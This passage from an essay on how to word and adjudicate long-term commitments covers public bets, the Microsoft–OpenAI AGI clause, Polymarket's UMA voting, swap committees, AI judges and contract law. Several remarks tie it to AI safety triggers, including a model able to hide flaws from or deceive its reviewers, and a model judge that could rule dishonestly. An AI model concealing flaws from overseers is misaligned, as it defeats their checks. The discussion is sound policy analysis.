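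In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed to settle the bet by a numerical criterion instead of a judge. The science writer Matt Ridley, a friend of both men who believes that the virus came from the laboratory, described the new terms in the *Spectator* in December 2024. Rees would win if, by the end of that year, at least two of eleven listed public health agencies had said that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Pinker confirmed the change in a letter to the magazine. In *Betting men* (2024), he called the original bet "too-vague-to-settle" and explained that they had adopted the criterion and deadline of a Metaculus question.

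That question, written by a user called Tamay with others, resolved as No on 2 January 2025. On the agreed terms, Pinker won.

The new criterion was easy to check, but it depended on whether health agencies would take a public position. Ridley went through the list a few weeks before the deadline. The CDC had taken no position, and neither had its counterparts in Europe, Canada, South Korea, Japan, Singapore, Hong Kong and Germany. The Chinese agency was never likely to blame a Chinese laboratory, and Ridley thought the WHO would follow China's line. The eleventh, Public Health England, had closed in 2021, before the two men adopted the list. Because silence counted for Pinker, he would win even if none of the agencies had investigated, just as he would if they had all investigated and found no leak.

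In 2023, before the deadline, the US Energy Department and the FBI both favoured a laboratory origin, but they did not count because neither is a health agency. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that the CIA had reached the same conclusion with low confidence. That was too late, and the CIA was not on the list either.

By the time the bet ended, both bettors leaned towards a laboratory leak, which would mean that Rees should have won. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted towards the laboratory, and Pinker, though still uncertain, put the chance of a leak at 60%. This looks like a missed trigger, but nobody can be sure. In *COVID's origins*, a 2026 article, 23 of the 27 original members of the WHO's advisory group on the subject wrote that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin, though not with certainty.

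A judge who ruled on the balance of probabilities could have chosen Pinker in January 2021, Rees at the end of 2024 based on the bettors' own estimates, and Pinker again based on the advisory group's report. A judge who required proof of a leak would have chosen Pinker every time. The standard of proof mattered more than the identity of the judge, and Rees and Pinker could have set it in a single sentence in 2017. A safety policy or law that defines an AI catastrophe by the number of deaths also needs to state a standard of proof, because people will usually be able to count the dead but may argue for years about whether a model caused the deaths. The drafter has to decide which side wins if that dispute is never resolved.

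Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had covered a debate on COVID-19's origin held before paid judges. He bet that two more years of evidence would not lead superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments, to favour a laboratory leak. He kept the terms private to avoid influencing the result. In *Open Thread 446*, he announced that he had won $250,000 because the latest poll showed the forecasters still favouring a natural origin at about the same rate. Unlike the eleven agencies, the forecasters give an opinion when asked, so his criterion was bound to produce an answer and the bet could not be decided by their silence. The result still depended on the beliefs of informed people, who could all be wrong.

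### An audit of the site

Kapor–Kurzweil and Rees–Pinker are two of the site's best-known bets, and the bettors took more trouble over them than most do. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen reviewed the whole site in 2017 for *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*. He found 29 bets, nine of them finished, and about 207 open predictions that nobody had bet against.

Of the predictions whose date had passed, Gwern judged more than three times as many false as true, although he marked generously and skipped the hardest. His list appears to contain 10 that came true, 33 that did not and 19 that he left undecided. It also has 21, some not yet due, that he considered too vague or absurd to judge. One is "You Are Immortal", and another predicts that people will stop thinking of time as a line and come to see it as "a polarity between content and context".

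The undecided entries are more useful to a drafter, because many of them look precise. One predicted that 2007 would be the peak year for American carbon dioxide emissions from energy, but set no date for deciding it. Another predicted the greatest worldwide snowfall on record, but named no source for that record. If the counts are right, nearly a third of the expired predictions were undecided, though a few hours of research might have settled some of them.

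These were predictions, which needed only the site's approval. A bet also needs an opponent, who has a reason to object to loose wording before putting money down. Gwern, for example, offered to bet against four predictions. The person who had forecast that Turkey's president would be convicted or flee the country by 2020 showed interest, and the two began by renegotiating the terms. A company that writes its own safety policy has no such opponent, so its promises start out closer to the site's predictions than to its bets.

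Gwern had heard of no complaints that the foundation had misjudged any of the nine finished bets. This is reassuring but weak evidence. If one decision in four gave the loser grounds to complain, there would still be about a 7.5% chance of nine decisions without a complaint. The foundation also decides a bet only when the bettors fail to agree on a winner or one has died, so it may have decided few of the nine, or none. Even the Rees–Pinker dispute, the kind of case a site needs a judge for, ended with the bettors choosing a criterion themselves.

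There were few cases partly because betting on Long Bets is expensive. Gwern compared it with investing the money and donating it later, assuming that the site's fund earned 3% a year and an ordinary share index 7%. On those figures, a bettor needs at least a 54% chance of winning for a two-year bet to raise more for charity. Beyond about 18 years, even a certain win would raise less, and the Turing test bet runs for 27 years. Gwern recommended that the foundation wind the site down or reform it, starting with the even odds.

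### Two bets on AI between individuals

Most bets on AI don't involve an institution. The bettors agree on terms in a blog post, and one of them may end up assessing the result. Alexander made such a bet in 2022 about image generators, which then often jumbled the parts of a complicated scene. He wrote five descriptions, such as a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert, and bet a commenter called Vitor $100 that AI would be able to draw such scenes by June 2025. A model would produce ten images for each description. Alexander would win if, for at least three of the five descriptions, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail.

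Three months later, Alexander announced in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* that Google's Imagen had won him the bet. Imagen did not generate images of people at the time, so he had replaced the human figures with robots, and he had judged the pictures himself. Many readers disagreed with his verdict. Edwin Chen, who runs the data-labelling company Surge AI, then asked his professional labellers to examine the images, and they found against Alexander. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

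Newer models eventually drew the scenes properly. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), Alexander reported that the bet's official judge, Gwern, agreed he had won.

Although the criterion contained many numbers, the 2022 dispute was entirely over the phrase about every detail. To apply that phrase, someone has to look at a picture and decide whether the bell is on the llama's tail or merely near it, and whether a robot can stand in for a child. Alexander wanted to see success and judged that he had, apparently in good faith. His mistake did little harm because he published the images, so his readers could check them. Outsiders can't check the result when a company tests its own model and publishes only the conclusion.

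The bet's numbers were more lenient than they look. A model with only a 30% chance of getting a scene right in each image will produce at least one correct image in a set of ten about 97% of the time. The bet therefore tested whether AI could draw such a scene at all, which suits an argument about what the technology can do. A promise about what a model does reliably would need a different count.

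The economist Bryan Caplan, of George Mason University, went further and made a bet in which he would grade all the answers himself. After ChatGPT earned a D on one of his midterm exams, he bet Barnett, who wrote the Metaculus question about the Turing test, that no AI would earn an A on five out of six of his exams by January 2029. Caplan therefore stood to gain from grading harshly.

Caplan did not grade harshly. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* (2023), a few months after the bet, he gave GPT-4 73 points out of 100, which would have been among the best scores in the class. The model might have seen the suggested answers in training, because Caplan had already published them with the exam, so he tried a newer exam. GPT-4 earned an A again. Models have advanced so far since then that the outcome of the bet is hardly in doubt.

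Caplan had a reason to mark fairly, because unfair marks would have damaged his long public record of bets. He also published the answers with his marks, so other economists could grade them too. But 73 points made an A only on Caplan's own scale, and he knew which answers came from a machine. A less scrupulous grader could have taken a few points off each essay without anyone being able to prove bias. Mixing the AI's answers with those of Caplan's students before he marked them would have removed most of that risk with almost no extra work.

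## Choosing who judges

Caplan could judge his own bet because he had a reputation to protect and published the marks he gave. Few AI commitments have both safeguards. Calder named a retired auditor, but it could have kept the decision for itself, set up a panel, held a public vote or let an AI model decide.

A drafter comparing these judges needs to know whether each one gains from either result, understands the subject, can see the evidence, costs little enough to use, and will still exist when the commitment comes due. No judge does well on all five. Most of the people who know advanced AI best work for the companies that build it or own shares in those companies. METR, which has reviewed developers' internal evidence, sees only what a developer agrees to show it. The Long Now Foundation may outlast most AI companies but has no special knowledge of AI.

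The ratings in this table are rough and assume a ten-year horizon.

| Judge | Independence | Knowledge | Access to evidence | Cost of a decision | Chance of lasting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A party to the commitment | None | High | Full | Low | Good |
| A named individual | High at first, but can change | Depends on the choice | What the parties supply | Moderate | Fair |
| A panel formed when needed | High if both sides choose it | High | What the parties supply | High | Good, if someone has the power to appoint it |
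| A vote of token holders | Low if voters can bet | Uneven | Public evidence only | Low | Uncertain |
| A standing industry committee | Low to moderate | High | Public evidence, plus what members know | Low once it exists | Good while the industry needs it |
| An AI model fixed in advance | High, unless a party built it | Broad, but increasingly out of date | Whatever its instructions allow | Very low | Poor, unless someone keeps a copy |

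### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft and OpenAI tried several of these judges to decide whether OpenAI had achieved AGI, then dropped the question. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI planned to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI, which OpenAI's charter defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the wording from 2019 until the clause ended seven years later.

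At first, one of the parties was also the judge. According to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*, OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI, so Microsoft could have lost its access as soon as OpenAI declared that it had. The board had wide discretion because the charter's definition doesn't specify how much work counts as "most", or whether a system qualifies if it could do the work but nobody has yet used it to do so.

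In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that a 2023 agreement had added a financial criterion, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems had "the ability to generate" the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in all. The target looked distant because, as The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* noted, OpenAI did not expect its first annual profit until 2029.

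Despite its dollar figure, the test isn't mechanical, because the reported wording depends on whether OpenAI's systems could earn $100 billion, not on whether the company has earned it. An accountant can check past profits, but someone has to forecast future ones, and the forecast depends on the period, the prices and what competitors do. Profit is also a loose proxy for AGI. A very popular product could meet the test without coming close to AGI. If several companies reached AGI together and competed on price, OpenAI might never earn enough to meet it.

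In October 2025 the companies agreed that a panel of independent experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). Less now depended on the panel's decision, because Microsoft's rights to models and products would run until 2032 even if AGI came sooner. But if the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would still stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel confirmed AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

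OpenAI did not announce who would appoint the experts, how many there would be or how sure they had to be. Under the published terms, the panel would act only after OpenAI declared AGI. That was tolerable in this contract because OpenAI stood to gain from declaring AGI, so the main danger was a premature declaration. Safety policies usually create the opposite incentive. A company that must pay for stronger safeguards once its model is dangerous gains by never declaring it dangerous, and a panel that only checks declarations would then never meet.

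In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but two months later they dropped both. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) published in April, OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same share of its revenue until the end of 2030, up to a fixed total and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032, though other companies can now have one too.

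OpenAI said it made the change to provide certainty and predictability, which both sides had reason to want. If the panel had a one in five chance each year of verifying AGI, Microsoft would have had only a 33% chance of still receiving payments after five years. With a fixed date, Microsoft can plan on the income, and OpenAI knows the most it will pay. OpenAI can also sell through any cloud provider immediately, without first persuading a panel that it has built AGI.

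The question probably mattered less to both companies by then, too. In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026), the analyst Wes Miller reads the new terms as an admission that neither company clearly leads the field anymore. Another analyst, David Berry, points out that Microsoft was reducing its exposure to OpenAI and working with Anthropic. A company with several suppliers has less reason to fight over what happens when one of them reaches AGI.

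The new terms provide certainty, but the payments no longer depend on AGI. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2027, it will still pay until 2030 or until it reaches the cap. Two companies dividing money can accept that. Calder can't replace its trigger with a date, because the danger to its reviewers depends on what its models can do.

### A vote of token holders

Polymarket, one of the largest prediction markets, relies on a crowd to judge disputed outcomes. Its users trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Once the outcome seems clear, anyone can propose a result by putting down a bond, and the result stands if nobody challenges it within a set period. After a second challenge, the question goes to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Each token carries one vote, voting lasts two to four days, and voters on the losing side forfeit part of their stake to the winners.

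According to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), this was still the procedure in October 2026. By then, Polymarket was testing a new version of its platform with interchangeable methods for reporting outcomes (Smith 2026, *Polymarket Tests Protocol V2 for More Complex Prediction Markets*).

A UMA voter earns money by voting with the majority, whether or not the majority is right. UMA defends this reward using the work of the game theorist Thomas Schelling, who observed that people who have to coordinate without talking tend to settle on an obvious choice. Two strangers told to meet somewhere in New York might both go to Times Square at noon. If the truth is the obvious choice, voters who are only trying to match each other will vote for it.

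Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, replies that people rarely pay to dispute a question with an obvious answer. Where the answer isn't obvious, voters may settle on a common prejudice or a shared misreading, and the system pays them for it. Unlike an arbitrator, they also give no reasons that anyone could examine.

The objection holds for hard cases, but many disputes are easy. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, found that more than half of the challenges they studied arose because somebody had proposed a result before the time set in the rules. A crowd can easily correct that sort of mistake. A long-term AI commitment is more likely to produce hard disputes, where voters have little to guide them except each other.

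### Voters with money on the outcome

A UMA voter can also hold a bet on the question being decided. In May 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* traced voters through public blockchain records. It found that at least 60% of active UMA voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and that in roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct stake in the result (summarised in Chepkova 2026, *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*). In most disputes the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power.

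*Barron's* found conflicts far more often. It took a random sample of 50 Polymarket questions that UMA voters had settled over four months. Some of the voters had active bets on 36 of the questions (72%), and their votes matched their bets every time (Devor, 2026, *Polymarket's Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes*). Sampling error can't explain the gap between 72% and one in five, since a sample of 50 puts the true share between about 58% and 83%. The two newspapers probably matched wallets to accounts differently or covered different periods.

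A vote that matches a bet doesn't prove that the bet caused the vote. Somebody who honestly believes the answer is "yes" will buy "yes" and vote "yes". UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, told *Barron's* that the conflicted votes were too small to change any result. A voter known as Scout, whom a UMA group expelled over allegations of manipulation, defended the practice to the *Journal*, saying the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". It is hard to find judges who are both knowledgeable and independent, and it is at least as hard in AI.

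Polymarket replied that only 0.21% of its markets had gone to a UMA vote in the previous twelve months, and that voters who get the answer wrong lose money. The low percentage should not reassure a drafter much, because Polymarket lists a vast number of routine contracts on prices and sports that hardly anyone would dispute. Nearly 2,000 markets were still contested over a year, with about $5 billion at stake, according to Market Briefs. A question such as whether a model can "reliably" deceive its reviewers would very likely be contested too.

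A separate danger is that an attacker could buy enough tokens to control the vote. UMA's protection is that this should cost more than the attack could earn. In 2025 the ten largest voters held about 6.5 million tokens, roughly 30% of those used in an average vote, which implies a turnout of about 22 million. At the price of 51 cents that *Barron's* gave in May 2026, 22 million tokens were worth about $11 million. Trading in a single Polymarket question has exceeded $200 million.

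The comparison exaggerates the danger somewhat. Trading volume counts the same contract each time it changes hands, so the possible winnings are smaller than the volume, and anyone buying millions of tokens would drive up their price. A corrupt vote would probably also reduce the value of the attacker's tokens. But as Liu and colleagues point out, that loss is unrelated to what the attacker gains on a particular question, and the cheated traders receive none of it.

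They propose that voters put up stakes at least as large as the possible gain from a false result, and that anyone who posts a bond can appeal to a trusted reviewer. In a simulation based on past Polymarket data, 99% of the questions the system accepted needed no more than about $120 in rewards to attract enough voters. The design depends on a reviewer whom both sides trust, so the drafter must still choose a judge.

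### A suit and a bitcoin sale

One of Polymarket's largest disputes concerned a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit in public between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, without a tie. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) reports that some traders thought this was a suit and others thought it lacked the traditional elements. The first proposed result was "yes", but after nine days of disputes the final result was "no".

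The rules didn't define a suit. A menswear expert told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition but that most people would not think of it as a suit, so even a fair judge could have ruled either way. UMA voters had decided in May that a similar outfit didn't count, which gave them a defensible reason to say "no" again. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reported accusations that large token holders had rigged the vote, but it reported no proof, and Lambur denied the accusations. Of the $242 million traded, more than 57% came in the last six days, after the market should have closed, when people were betting mainly on how the judges would rule.

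The dispute of June 2026 was about timing. Polymarket had asked whether Strategy, a company that holds a large amount of bitcoin, would sell any by 31 May. Strategy sold 32 bitcoins for about $2.5 million between 26 and 31 May. It disclosed the sale in a filing with the US securities regulator on 1 June, so the public evidence came a day after the deadline.

On 1 June, after the deadline, Polymarket added a note to the market page: "Confirmation achieved outside of the market's time frame does not qualify." Two days later, 98.6% of the voting power supported "no", according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). One trader, who said he had lost $500,000, argued that the voters had no choice because the answer was now in the rules.

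He was probably right about who had made the decision. The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026) stated that Polymarket cannot override a UMA vote, but Polymarket has little need to if the voters follow its notes. *Barron's* describes voters doing so in a market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March. A voter with about 10% of the votes announced a "yes" on a chat server, and the odds of "yes" rose as high as 96.5%. Then Polymarket published a note to the contrary, dozens of voters switched, and the market resolved to "no". In another case, Polymarket thought the voters were wrong and refunded traders.

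Two holders of "yes" contracts sued Polymarket in New York in July over the Strategy market, alleging breach of contract and deceptive practices, according to The Block's *Two traders sue Polymarket over disputed resolution of Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). The Defiant's *Traders Sue Polymarket, CEO Coplan Over Strategy Market Decision* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs describe Strategy's filing as the market's designated source. If it was, the "no" result is hard to defend on the original wording, because Strategy stated in the filing that the sale happened in May.

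One more date in the rules would have prevented the argument. Calder's promise, for example, has one deadline for the test runs and a later one for publishing the results. The order of events also matters. In a16z crypto's *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*, the Stanford political economist Andrew Hall describes a contract on when a US government shutdown would end, as determined by a federal agency's website. Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the agency didn't update its page until the 13th, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost. That result was just as silly, but those traders could have read the rule before they bet.

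Kalshi, Polymarket's main American rival, decides the outcomes of all its own markets, which avoids anonymous voters but not disputes. In February 2026 both companies had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform at the Super Bowl. She danced and mouthed lyrics without a microphone during the halftime show. According to the law firm Steptoe, Polymarket ruled that she had performed, while Kalshi, whose rules excluded dancing without singing, found it unclear whether she had sung. Kalshi paid 74 cents to holders of "no" and 26 cents to holders of "yes", the last prices before it stopped trading.

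Kalshi's rules gave it that discretion, and splitting the payment is reasonable when a judge can't tell what happened. One trader still complained to the federal regulator about the decision. A safety commitment can rarely use the same remedy, though a judge could order partial safeguards if the clause provided for them.

### Two paid experts

The investor Saar Wilf founded Rootclaim, a project that uses explicit probability calculations to settle disputed questions. He offers to bet $100,000 on its conclusions, one of which was that COVID-19 came from a laboratory. Peter Miller, a programmer with no debating experience, took the bet. Rees and Pinker had waited years for evidence that would settle the same question, but Wilf and Miller agreed to let two judges decide which side had the better case.

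Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review* describes the arrangements. The judges were Will van Treuren, a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a background in bacteriology, and Eric Stansifer, a mathematician who had worked on virology. Each received $5,000 for about 100 hours of work, and their combined pay was 5% of the money at stake. They heard three sessions, each with ninety minutes of argument from each side and three hours of questions.

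Both judges ruled for Miller and a natural origin. Wilf and his colleagues did not accept that they had been wrong about the virus. They objected that a live debate favored the speaker with the better memory for detail, and that the judges had weighed the probabilities incorrectly. The complaint about the format is partly fair, because a judge has little chance to check a confident claim during a session. Written evidence and time to check it would have helped. But Wilf had agreed to both the format and the judges, and a loser can always object to how a judge weighed the evidence.

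Miller thought an unbiased judge had about an 80% chance of siding with him, which left about a 20% chance of losing with one judge. If two judges' errors were independent, the chance that both would find against him was 20% squared, or 4%. But the errors were not fully independent, because both judges heard the same speakers, and a bad performance or a misleading slide could have swayed them both. A panel reduces the effect of one judge's quirks much more than the effect of poor evidence.

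Agreeing on the judges can also take longer than the judging itself. Wilf had accepted a similar challenge from Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, and the two had spent a year without agreeing on whom to appoint. An AI commitment that leaves the choice of judges until a dispute arises needs to name somebody who will appoint them if the parties can't agree. Otherwise the side that benefits from delay can keep objecting to candidates.

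### The committees for credit default swaps

A credit default swap works like insurance on a loan. The buyer pays a regular fee, and the seller pays out if the borrower suffers a "credit event", such as failing to make a payment. It can be hard to tell whether a credit event has occurred, and thousands of contracts may depend on the answer. Since 2009, regional Determinations Committees have decided this once for the whole market, under International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) rules.

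A full committee has fifteen votes, ten for banks that deal in the swaps and five for investors. Its main findings need an 80% majority, or twelve votes, so the ten dealers need at least two investors to carry a decision, and any four members can block it. When a committee can't reach 80%, the question goes to three outside experts, who must be unanimous to overrule a clear majority of the members.

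These committees can decide quickly. On 1 March 2012 the European committee found that Greece had not yet suffered a credit event. Eight days later it unanimously found that one had occurred, because Greece had since used its powers to force reluctant bondholders into a debt exchange.

The members know the market because they trade in it, so they may hold the contracts they rule on. A bank that has sold protection saves money when the committee finds no credit event. In his article for a16z crypto, Hall compares the committees with UMA and lists the complaints against them: opacity, possible conflicts of interest and inconsistent outcomes. He calls ISDA's own 2024 review of the problems "remarkably candid".

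The conflict is similar to UMA's, but the committees have better protection against it. The member firms are publicly known, and a firm can't buy more votes. Members also rule on similar questions repeatedly. A bank that sells protection on one borrower may buy it on the next, so a bad precedent could cost it money later. That gives members some reason to prefer consistent rulings, even when a particular ruling hurts them.

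AI developers could set up a committee like this to decide when a model has become dangerous. It would have plenty of knowledge but lack the balance of interests, because every developer on it would owe the same safeguards and benefit from a precedent that delayed them. The committee would need members who bear the risk, or at least enough outsiders to block a finding that a model is not yet dangerous.

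### An AI model fixed in advance

Hall proposes that each contract name an exact version of an AI model and the exact instructions it will receive, so that traders can inspect both before they bet. When the contract is due to be resolved, somebody runs the model with those instructions, it searches the permitted sources, and its answer determines who gets paid. The model owns no tokens and nobody can bribe it. Hall thinks the model doesn't have to be perfect as long as it is predictable, because traders can allow for its known tendencies.

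It would also be cheap. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) reports that UMA has an experimental AI system that is right about 90% of the time and costs about half a cent per question. At that price, the $10,000 that Wilf and Miller's judges received would pay for two million answers.

Kota ran a larger test on 1,189 questions that Kalshi had already settled. Three models, GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, received the same search results and had to determine what had happened. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time. Letting the three vote, with more weight for confident answers, raised this to 83.4%. If three judges are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of them will be right about 91% of the time. Voting helped much less here because the models tended to get the same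 questions wrong.

When the models debated, accuracy fell to about 76%, lower than any of the three achieved alone, because confident models persuaded others to abandon correct answers. Human panels could have the same problem, and might do better if their members wrote down their individual views before discussing the case.

The most useful result for a drafter is that when all three models gave the same answer with high confidence, which happened on 47% of the questions, they were right 97.9% of the time. On the rest, the voting system's accuracy works out to only about 71%. Since 59% of all the answers were "no", that isn't much better than guessing "no" every time. Kota therefore suggests sending those questions to people. The models in the test were small or old by the standards of December 2026, and current ones would surely score higher. The gap between easy and hard questions may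 shrink more slowly, because the wording of some questions makes them hard.

Wen and colleagues tested five models only on disputed questions, using 259 Polymarket markets, and told them to use information from before the final decision. DeepSeek V3.1 did best, matching the official result 89.6% of the time. However, the official result came from Polymarket's settlement process, so a model that ruled "yes" on Zelenskyy's suit would have been marked wrong. A high score means that the models could often stand in for that process, reproducing its mistakes as well as its correct decisions.

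The same researchers asked models to predict from the rules alone which markets people would dispute. On a test where guessing would score 50%, the best model scored 57%. Most disputes seem to start with events that nobody had in mind when they wrote the rules. A drafter will probably learn more by inventing awkward outcomes and applying the clause to each than by polishing the clause's wording.

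Hall admits that a model can misread a source, and that somebody could plant false stories where it will look for evidence. Committing to a model in advance lets honest traders with access to it predict the result, but it also lets a dishonest party privately test thousands of versions of a press release until one produces the answer they want, which they couldn't do with a human judge.

A long horizon makes this worse and adds problems that a market lasting a few months doesn't have. Companies withdraw old models from service, so a contract from 2026 might name a judge that nobody can run in 2031. The parties could choose an open-weight model, which anyone can download, and leave copies with several custodians. But the training data of a 2026 model would contain nothing about the tests, systems or vocabulary of 2031, so the model would have to rely on whatever material was available to it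 when it judged. It might even judge an accurate report implausible, because AI could do much less when it was trained.

Calder could instead write down how to choose the model in 2031, for example by taking the three strongest from different developers and accepting only a unanimous answer. It would have a judge that understands the evidence, but it couldn't test that judge before signing. Okafor, or someone like her, would still have to decide the cases on which the models disagree. The clause would also have to exclude any model built by Calder or trained on its models' output, since a model that can hide flaws from human reviewers might also judge dishonestly.

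## How contract law weighs words against purpose

After naming Okafor as its judge, Calder still has to decide how she should read the promise. She could apply the words as written, or ask what Calder wanted to achieve and depart from the words when they fail to achieve it. Courts have faced the same choice in contract disputes for centuries without settling it, but their disagreements show what a drafter needs to write down.

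### When purpose can change a number

The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of American contract law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It isn't a statute, but courts often follow it. Open Casebook's *Interpretation* reprints section 202 with the official comments. Under that section, courts give "great weight" to the parties' principal purpose if they can identify one, and may adjust even explicit language to fit it.

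In one of the official examples, a divorced father agrees to pay $1,200 a year for his son until the boy enters college, and $2,200 a year while he studies. At 19 the son finishes school and goes into the army. He hasn't entered college, so under the literal wording the father still owes $1,200 a year. But if a court finds that the agreement's main purpose was to pay for the son's maintenance and education, the father owes nothing during the military service.

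Courts can treat exact figures the same way. If a contract for horsemeat scraps requires "minimum 50% protein", and both traders know that their trade counts 49.5% as 50%, 49.5% is enough. In another example, a contract sets a royalty of 50 cents per 1,000 feet of pipe for output up to five million feet a year, and 30 cents for output above that. Read literally, the contract would require a royalty of $2,000 on four million feet but only $1,800 on six million. A court would apply the lower rate only to the excess, so the royalty on six million feet would be $2,800.

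These examples depend on a trade custom or an absurd result, and a drafter can't count on either. Under section 203, courts also give specific and exact terms more weight than general language. If Calder opened its policy with a paragraph about keeping its reviewers effective and then promised to act at 20 flaws, a court would probably apply the 20-flaw threshold. A drafter who wants the purpose to override the number has to say so in the clause that contains the number.

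It also helps to say whether the number is what matters or only evidence of it. Open Casebook's *Breach*, which reprints the Restatement's rules on conditions, gives the example of an insurer that covers theft from a safe only if the burglar leaves visible marks of force on every door. A burglar picks the outer lock without leaving a mark and punches out the inner one. If the insurer required the marks merely to guard against false claims, other good evidence of a break-in is enough, and the insurer must pay. In another example, a buyer agrees to purchase a house if he can get a mortgage from a named bank. If the bank refuses and the seller offers him a loan on identical terms, the seller's loan ordinarily doesn't satisfy the condition.

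Calder's test score could work like the marks or like the mortgage. If the score is only evidence, proof that a model had hidden flaws in its real work would trigger the promise even if the model had scored 3. If the score is the condition itself, that proof would not trigger the promise.

### When the condition is somebody's satisfaction

Section 228 covers promises that depend on whether one of the parties is satisfied. Courts prefer to ask whether a reasonable person in that party's position would be satisfied, when it is practicable to tell, rather than whether the party actually is. Page, in *The Law Of Contracts*, describes the same strong preference except in matters of personal taste. A person who commissions a portrait, for example, can reject it because they honestly dislike it.

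Courts can apply the same good-faith standard to business judgements as to judgements about a portrait. In *Mattei v. Hopper* (1958), a developer agreed to buy land for a shopping centre if he could first obtain leases that satisfied him. The California Supreme Court thought that judging a lease involved too many factors for a reasonable-person test, so it required only that he decide in good faith. Judging whether a model is safe enough probably involves at least as many factors.

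The Restatement treats an outside judge differently. Suppose an owner agrees to pay a builder $20,000 once the owner's architect is satisfied with some repairs and issues a certificate. If the architect honestly refuses, the builder gets nothing, even if other experts think the work is fine. But the builder can recover the money if the architect admits to being satisfied but withholds the certificate, fails to inspect the work properly, or makes a gross mistake about the facts.

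Under those rules, Okafor's decision would bind Calder even if every other auditor disagreed with her, as long as she examined the evidence and gave her honest opinion. Calder may want that finality. If it doesn't, it can require a conclusion that a reasonable auditor could reach, but then someone else has to decide whether hers meets that standard.

Section 205 imposes a duty of good faith on both parties to every contract. Eisenberg (2018), in *Foundational Principles of Contract Law*, explains that a party must honestly believe its conduct is proper, and that this belief must be rational but need not be reasonable. The duty matters for triggers because a party that prevents a condition from occurring, in breach of good faith, can lose the benefit of that condition. An owner who colludes with the architect to withhold the certificate still has to pay. A developer that kept its strongest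 model away from the agreed test would be preventing the trigger in much the same way.

### What a judge may hear

A judge can weigh a contract's purpose only after someone proves what it was. American courts disagree about when a party may use evidence from outside the document. The leading case for admitting such evidence began in 1960, when the contractor Thomas Drayage agreed to replace the cover of a Pacific Gas and Electric steam turbine. According to Quimbee's *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. G.W. Thomas Drayage & Rigging Co*, Thomas promised to indemnify the utility for loss "resulting from injury to property". The cover fell and did about $25,000 of damage to the turbine.

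Thomas offered evidence that both sides had meant the words to cover only other people's property. The trial judge thought the words plainly covered the turbine and refused to let that evidence contradict them. The intermediate appeal court also found a plain meaning, but the opposite one, as Klass (2016) points out in *On Plain Meaning and Pacific Gas*.

In 1968 the California Supreme Court reversed the trial judge. Chief Justice Roger Traynor wrote that a judge who finds a plain meaning is already relying on outside evidence, the judge's own education and experience of language. Under his rule, a party can use outside evidence to support any meaning the words can reasonably have.

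New York's highest court took the opposite view in *W.W.W. Associates v. Giancontieri* (1990). A contract for the sale of land let "either party" cancel if a lawsuit over the property was still pending on 1 June 1987. The sellers cancelled the next day. The buyer argued that the clause was meant to protect only the buyer, and that the sellers had let the lawsuit drag on because the land had gained value. The court refused to consider evidence for this because the clause was clear and the parties had declared the document to be their full agreement. Most American states take an approach closer to New York's than to California's.

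In California, a party can argue years later that a clear number meant something else, while in New York a judge may confidently enforce a meaning that neither party had. Outside evidence also becomes less reliable over time, because witnesses forget, leave or die, and the surviving emails may favour whoever kept them. The drafter can reduce both risks by putting the purpose and a few decided examples in the document, where judges in either state will read them.

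Outside evidence may also show that the parties never agreed. In *Joyner v. Adams*, a 1987 North Carolina case reprinted by Open Casebook, a developer owed years of extra rent unless he had prepared all the lots in an office park for individual leases by 30 September 1980. By then, one lot had water, sewers and roads but no building. The landowner thought construction had to be at least ready to start, while the developer thought the services were enough. The trial judge found that each had meant something different, interpreted the doubtful words against the developer because he had written them, and awarded the landowner $93,695.75.

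The appeal court sent the case back. Two experienced parties had negotiated the clause together, so neither counted as its author. The outcome depended on whether either party knew, or had reason to know, what the other meant. One agreed example, such as a serviced lot without a building, would have prevented the lawsuit.

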